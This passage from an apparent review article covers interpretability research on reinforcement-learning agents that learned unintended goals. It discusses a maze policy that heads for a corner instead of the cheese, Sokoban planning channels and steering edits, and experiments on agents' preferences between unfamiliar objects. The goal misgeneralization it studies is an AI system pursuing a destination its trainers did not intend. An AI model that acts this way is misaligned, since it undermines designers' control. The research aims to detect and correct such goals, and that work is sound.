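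The method also requires training episodes in which the behaviors lead to different results. In the original CoinRun training, reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level looked the same in every successful episode, so an experimenter would have had no basis for assigning the two behaviors to different parts of the network.

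## Goal signals in policies that pursue the wrong goal

Gradient routing assigns behaviors to parts of a network before training, so it can't help with a policy that has already learned the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues trained such policies in CoinRun and a maze game. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked inside one of the maze policies for the goals it pursues.

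### A maze agent with two destinations

The agent starts at the bottom left of a maze and receives a reward of 10 for reaching a piece of cheese, which ends the episode. During training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right. The policy has 3.5 million weights and 15 convolutional layers, and its input is a 64 × 64 pixel image of the maze. The mazes contain no loops, so only one direct path connects any two squares.

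When the cheese can be anywhere, the agent goes to it in some mazes and heads for the top-right corner in others. Mini and colleagues tested whether the maze's layout predicts which it will do. They used about 5,200 mazes with a decision square, where the paths to the cheese and the corner separate. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. A logistic regression using three distances was right 82.4% of the time on held-out mazes. The agent was less likely to reach the cheese when the cheese was far from the corner, many steps from the decision square, or far from the decision square in a straight line.

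The effect of straight-line distance is surprising because an efficient route-finder's choices would depend only on the number of steps. Mini and colleagues conclude that seeing the cheese nearby activates the agent's pursuit of it. The evidence for this is modest. Leaving out straight-line distance lowered the accuracy only from 82.4% to 81.7%, and among 13 networks trained with cheese regions of different sizes, the effect disappeared in three and reversed in one.

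"Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network" describes the policy as having several goals that depend on context. The paper's regression also fits a single fixed rule. Under that rule, the cheese and the corner both attract the agent, and the cheese attracts it less from farther away. Choosing between these descriptions requires evidence from inside the network.

### Eleven channels that track the cheese

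A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a map of 16 × 16 activations. Mini and colleagues viewed these maps with the cheese in different places and found 11 channels that track its position. In channel 55, for example, positive activations appear where the cheese is.

To test whether the network uses the location of the cheese, the researchers replaced the activations of the 11 channels with those from another maze. If the channels matter only because they give this location, activations from a maze with the cheese in the same place should change nothing. Across 200 mazes, the replacement changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

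The channels may still have influence in the 60% of cases outside the 40% figure. In those cases, the new location may lie in the same direction from the decision square, or the agent may have been heading for the corner anyway. The 11% figure shows that the channels carry something besides the cheese's location.

Another test included random channels as a null model. Mini and colleagues measured how much the replacement changed the action probabilities, averaged over every open square in 30 mazes.

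| Replaced channels | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Changing the cheese's location increased the effect for the tracking channels but not for the random ones, but about 70% of the tracking channels' effect remained when the cheese stayed in the same place. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that this dependence on location is weaker than they would expect if the channels carried only the cheese's location. They add that their selection may have favored channels with a large effect on the agent's actions.

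### Redirecting the agent with one activation

Mini and colleagues then carried out a form of the retargeting test. They set a single activation in channel 55 to 5.5, at the position corresponding to a chosen square in the maze, and left the layer's other 32,767 activations unchanged. The agent often went to the chosen area and ignored the real cheese. They chose 5.5 by trying several values in one maze, then used the same rule in the others. The edit therefore specified only a place, and the agent had to find the route itself.

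To measure the effect, they computed how strongly the policy favors the direct path to a square. If the path has t steps and the policy gives the correct actions the probabilities π₁ to πₜ, the score is their geometric mean:

P = (π₁ × π₂ × … × πₜ)^(1/t).

Mini and colleagues removed the cheese, targeted every open square in turn and averaged the scores. In 13 × 13 mazes, the average was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels, using a smaller value in each. Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. They conclude that the network has other circuits for finding cheese that they did not identify.

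These scores are probabilities per step, so they are higher than the chance of completing a whole path without error. A policy that took the right action with probability 0.647 at every step would complete a ten-step path without error only 1.3% of the time, and with probability 0.695, 2.6% of the time. An agent can recover from a wrong step and still arrive, so its real success rate could be much higher. The score also combines competence with choice of target, because it falls both when the agent heads elsewhere and when it moves hesitantly toward the target.

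The edits increased the score at every distance from the route to the top-right corner, but they worked less well for squares far from it. If these channels entirely controlled the agent's destination, the agent should reach any square equally well, so the corner apparently still attracted the agent after the edit. Editing several channels worked better than editing channel 55 alone, even when the single edit used a larger value, which suggests that the network stores the location redundantly.

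### Removing the cheese signal

Mini and colleagues also changed the whole layer at once, using steering vectors, which are patterns of activation that an experimenter adds or subtracts while the network runs. To make a cheese vector, they recorded the layer's activations at the start of a maze with the cheese present, then subtracted the activations for the same maze without it:

c = h(with cheese) − h(without cheese).

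They then replaced the activations h with h − c as the agent moved through the maze. Across 100 mazes, this greatly reduced the probability that the agent would turn toward the cheese at the decision square. The agent often behaved as if the maze contained no cheese, although in a few mazes it did not. A cheese vector from one maze also worked in others if their cheese was within about two squares of the original position.

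The agent can probably still reach the corner after this lesion. The unmodified policy heads toward the top right when a maze has no cheese, and subtracting the vector mostly reproduces this behavior in the mazes that Mini and colleagues illustrate. But over 100 mazes they measured only the action at the decision square, not how often or how efficiently the agent then reached the corner. They therefore have no competence score to compare with the drop in cheese-seeking.

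The result is therefore probably one half of a double dissociation. The other half would be a lesion that damages navigation but spares the preference for cheese, and Mini and colleagues did not try one.

They constructed a vector for the corner by altering each maze so that the agent could reach a higher square at the top right, then subtracting the activations for the original maze from those for the altered one. Adding this vector made the agent more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it did not make that less likely. Even if subtracting the vector had worked, it would have separated one destination from another, not a destination from the skill of reaching it.

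Subtracting the corner vector may fail because the attraction to the corner is stored in the weights, as a constant destination can be. The vector contains only what changes when the reachable corner moves up, so subtracting it would leave that attraction in place. Mini and colleagues suggest instead that the policy tracks how high a priority to give the corner, and that adding the vector raises this priority. Their explanation accounts for the effect of adding the vector but not for why subtracting it fails.

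### A goal or only the location of a target

The 11 channels hold a goal signal as defined earlier. They carry the cheese's position, p₁, but the experiments do not show that they also carry g₁, which makes the cheese a destination. Subtracting the cheese vector could also stop an agent trained to avoid cheese from avoiding it.

The agent's failures also suggest that something outside the channels affects whether it pursues the location they indicate. When Mini and colleagues inserted activations from a maze with cheese at the bottom right, the agent usually went to the top right. Adding the cheese vector in a maze that already contained cheese did not make the agent more likely to seek it. If stronger activations produced a stronger preference for cheese, the vector should have increased cheese-seeking, unless the effect had already reached its maximum.

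One way to separate the cheese's location from the policy's preference for it would be to retrain a copy of the policy to avoid cheese while still reaching the corner. If the same 11 channels continued to track the cheese, the change from seeking to avoiding must have happened elsewhere in the network, and comparing the two networks could help find it.

These channels are also of limited use for correcting the agent, because they track the cheese, the intended target. Mini and colleagues found no channels for the corner, the unintended destination, that would let them switch off its attraction. Their most direct attempt to weaken this attraction, subtracting the corner vector, failed.

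We also don't know whether the 11 channels form a structural module. Mini and colleagues selected them based on what activates them, and did not cluster the network's weights or train weight masks. The channels could be strongly connected to each other, or each could feed separately into layers that also process walls and routes.

### Planning circuits in Sokoban agents

Researchers have studied route-finding in more detail using Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent must push four boxes onto four targets. It cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The policies are recurrent convolutional networks called DRCs. They have three layers of 32 channels, with each channel arranged like the board, and run all three layers three times before every move. Their training does not give them a model of how moves change the board.

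In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) tested whether such a network represents its future moves. They trained linear probes, which predict a property from a weighted sum of activations. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next enter it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each probe could also predict that the event would never happen. The probes used only the activations at that square and did far better than similar probes given the board itself.

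Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. These plans became more accurate when the experimenters made the agent wait five steps before moving. In some levels, the network replaced a planned route that a wall or another box blocked, or changed which target a box would go to.

Bush and colleagues then added the probes' direction vectors to the activations to make the agent take a longer route than it normally would. The following success rates are from 200 levels with more than one route for the agent and 200 with more than one route for a box.

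| Layer edited | Agent's route | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

An edit counted as successful only if the agent still solved the level, so the successful edits changed the agent's route but not its objective. The edits to the cheese-tracking channels instead changed the destination, and the policy still had to find a route there. Because the agent still got every box to a target, a longer route does not count as the loss of competence needed for a double dissociation.

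Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that individual channels carry these plans, so a researcher can read them without a probe. They inspected all 96 channels of a DRC and labeled them by hand:

| Group | Channels | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | Squares from which a box will move in a given direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | Squares from which the agent will move in a given direction |
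| Combined paths | 29 | Planned movements in more than one direction |
| Next action | 8 | The agent's next move |
| Entities | 8 | Mainly targets, in some cases also boxes or the agent |
| Unlabeled | 21 | No clear pattern |

Taufeeque and colleagues call the first three groups path channels. They tested these channels by erasing what each had stored from the previous step and letting the network recompute the channel's activation from the current observation. Erasing all 59 path channels this way reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. The number of channels does not explain the difference, because erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced the share by 41.3%.

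This lesion removes only the channel's memory. The targets stay visible on the screen, so the network can immediately recompute their locations. The small effect of erasing the other channels is therefore little evidence about how much the agent depends on the channels that mark targets.

Taufeeque and colleagues also edited channels to make the agent choose a different move. This worked 86.3% of the time for box-movement channels and 53.2% for agent-movement channels, which affect the agent only when it is not pushing a box. Edits to the next-action channels worked about 99% of the time.

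Some weights connect the screen to the path channels and start the plan as short path segments next to boxes and targets. Other weights extend these segments one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Obstacles produce negative activations that spread back along a path and erase it, so another path can develop. When several directions compete at a square, the strongest suppresses the others. Taufeeque and colleagues found similar path channels and extension weights in four other networks trained from different random starting weights.

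### Whether the planner has a separate objective

Taufeeque and colleagues argue that this network is a mesa-optimizer, a term from Hubinger and colleagues (2019) for a trained model that pursues goals through its own internal reasoning. They say they can point to both its planning process and its learned value function. But they locate the value function in the path channels, which also carry the plan, so in their account the same channels represent where a box could go and how good that route is. Targets contribute positive activation, obstacles contribute negative, and the network favors the path with the stronger activation.

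The weights that start paths at targets, and not at other kinds of square, may be the closest thing to g₁. They stay the same from level to level, as we would expect for a goal that never changed during training. If an experimenter altered them so that paths started from another kind of square, the agent might use its existing planning skills to push boxes there. Taufeeque and colleagues did not report this test, and they leave identifying a model's goal to further research.

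The agent's preference for short routes is even harder to separate from its skills. The training reward subtracts 0.1 for every step, so shorter solutions score higher, but the path channels do not represent this penalty. The network usually chooses shorter paths because it extends all paths at about the same speed and shorter ones connect first.

To test this explanation, Taufeeque and colleagues gave the network two partly completed paths of 13 and 7 squares, each with 2 squares missing. The network chose the longer path, but when that path had 3 squares missing and the shorter one had 2, it chose the shorter. The preference thus results from how the planner searches, so changing it would probably mean changing the search.

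In contrast, some changes to the planner affect only skill. The original network solved a family of zigzag levels up to 15 × 15, and its plans faded before they reached across larger boards. Multiplying the recurrent weights by 1.2 extended the plans and let the network solve these levels up to 25 × 25. The agent still pushed boxes to targets, so its capability changed without a change in objective. But this does not show that a separate part of the network holds the objective, because strengthening the whole planner could preserve a preference that is spread throughout it.

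The path channels are partly specialized by direction, with separate channels for up, down, left and right. They divide the agent's capability, as the axis modules in the gridworld policies do, but this division appeared without a connection penalty.

### Consistent preferences between unfamiliar objects

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, compared many more destinations than the cheese and the corner. They trained 298 agents in 8 × 8 mazes. Each agent learned to reach one object, such as a red cross, and most then learned to reach a different one. Some mazes also contained an unrewarded distractor. Brown and Young then placed each agent in mazes with two objects, using all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which it reached first in 100 episodes per pair. Some of the 24 objects had colors or shapes that had never been training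 targets.

To test whether the choices were consistent, they gave each object a score V for each agent. The predicted probability that the agent chooses object A over object B is

1/(1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400)).

A lead of 200 points, for example, corresponds to a probability of about 76%. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of an agent's pairs and used them to predict its choices in the rest. In 89.73% of these remaining pairs, excluding those where the agent had almost no preference, the scores correctly predicted which object it would choose more often. The agents' choices were therefore mostly consistent, even though their training never required them to rank unfamiliar objects.

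This accuracy comes from observing the same agent's other choices. Predicting preferences from training history alone is harder, and Brown and Young built a separate model for it. In their model, an object's value is the sum of the values of its color and shape. Training on an object raises its value to a fixed level, and the increase goes to the features that the network learns most easily.

In a simplified version, all features start at zero and are equally easy to learn, and each training stage raises the target's value to 1. A target with value v before a stage therefore adds (1 − v)/2 to each of its two features. Training on a red cross gives red and cross a value of 0.5 each. A red ring then has a value of 0.5 from red alone, so training on it adds 0.25 to both red and ring. The final values are 0.75 for red, 0.5 for cross and 0.25 for ring. The agent would still prefer a blue cross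 to a blue ring, although its latest training rewarded only rings.

The real agents showed the same three effects. Preferences from the first stage persisted through the second, features that appeared in both targets became more attractive, and a familiar feature reduced learning about a new one. Agents also learned to prefer some features more easily than others. Shape generally mattered more than color, and crosses had the strongest effect.

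When Brown and Young considered only the choice between the two objects, the full model correctly predicted the preferred object in 79.03% of pairs. Its accuracy was 87.71% when the evaluation included the possibility of reaching neither. A version that ignored the first training stage had accuracies of 71.69% and 77.28% on the same two measures. Ignoring only the order of the stages lowered accuracy only slightly, to 78.58% and 87.10%. Each agent came from a single training run, so random variation between runs may account for some of the model's errors.

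### Why consistent preferences do not reveal a goal part

An agent can choose consistently between objects even if no part of its network ranks them or stores a destination. Its choices will be consistent if each object attracts it with a strength that depends on the object's color and shape. The same units that steer the agent around walls could produce this attraction.

In a policy with axis modules, for example, each module could separately learn to move more strongly toward crosses than toward rings. This policy could score the same as one that first compares the objects and then passes the preferred object's position to a general route-finder.

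Brown and Young inferred preferences from behavior and did not examine their networks' weights or activations. Their model represents what an agent values with hidden variables, which it calculates from the agent's training history. Ten of these variables summarize the preferences of a network with 4.8 million weights, but the network itself may not store ten corresponding numbers.

The scores may also reflect an agent's ability to recognize objects as well as its preferences among them. Black objects are the same color as the walls, so an agent might choose them less often because it has trouble detecting them. The color task described earlier could help separate these causes, because it requires the agent to use an object's appearance for something other than choosing a destination.

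The survival of an early preference is similarly ambiguous. If crosses never appear in the second stage, attraction to them does not lower the agent's reward, so training does not directly penalize it. The attraction could therefore survive whether it occupies a separate part of the network or is mixed with navigation.

The agents trained on two targets are well suited to the test proposed earlier, in which an experimenter restores some of a retrained policy's weights and checks whether the old preference returns with the skills intact.
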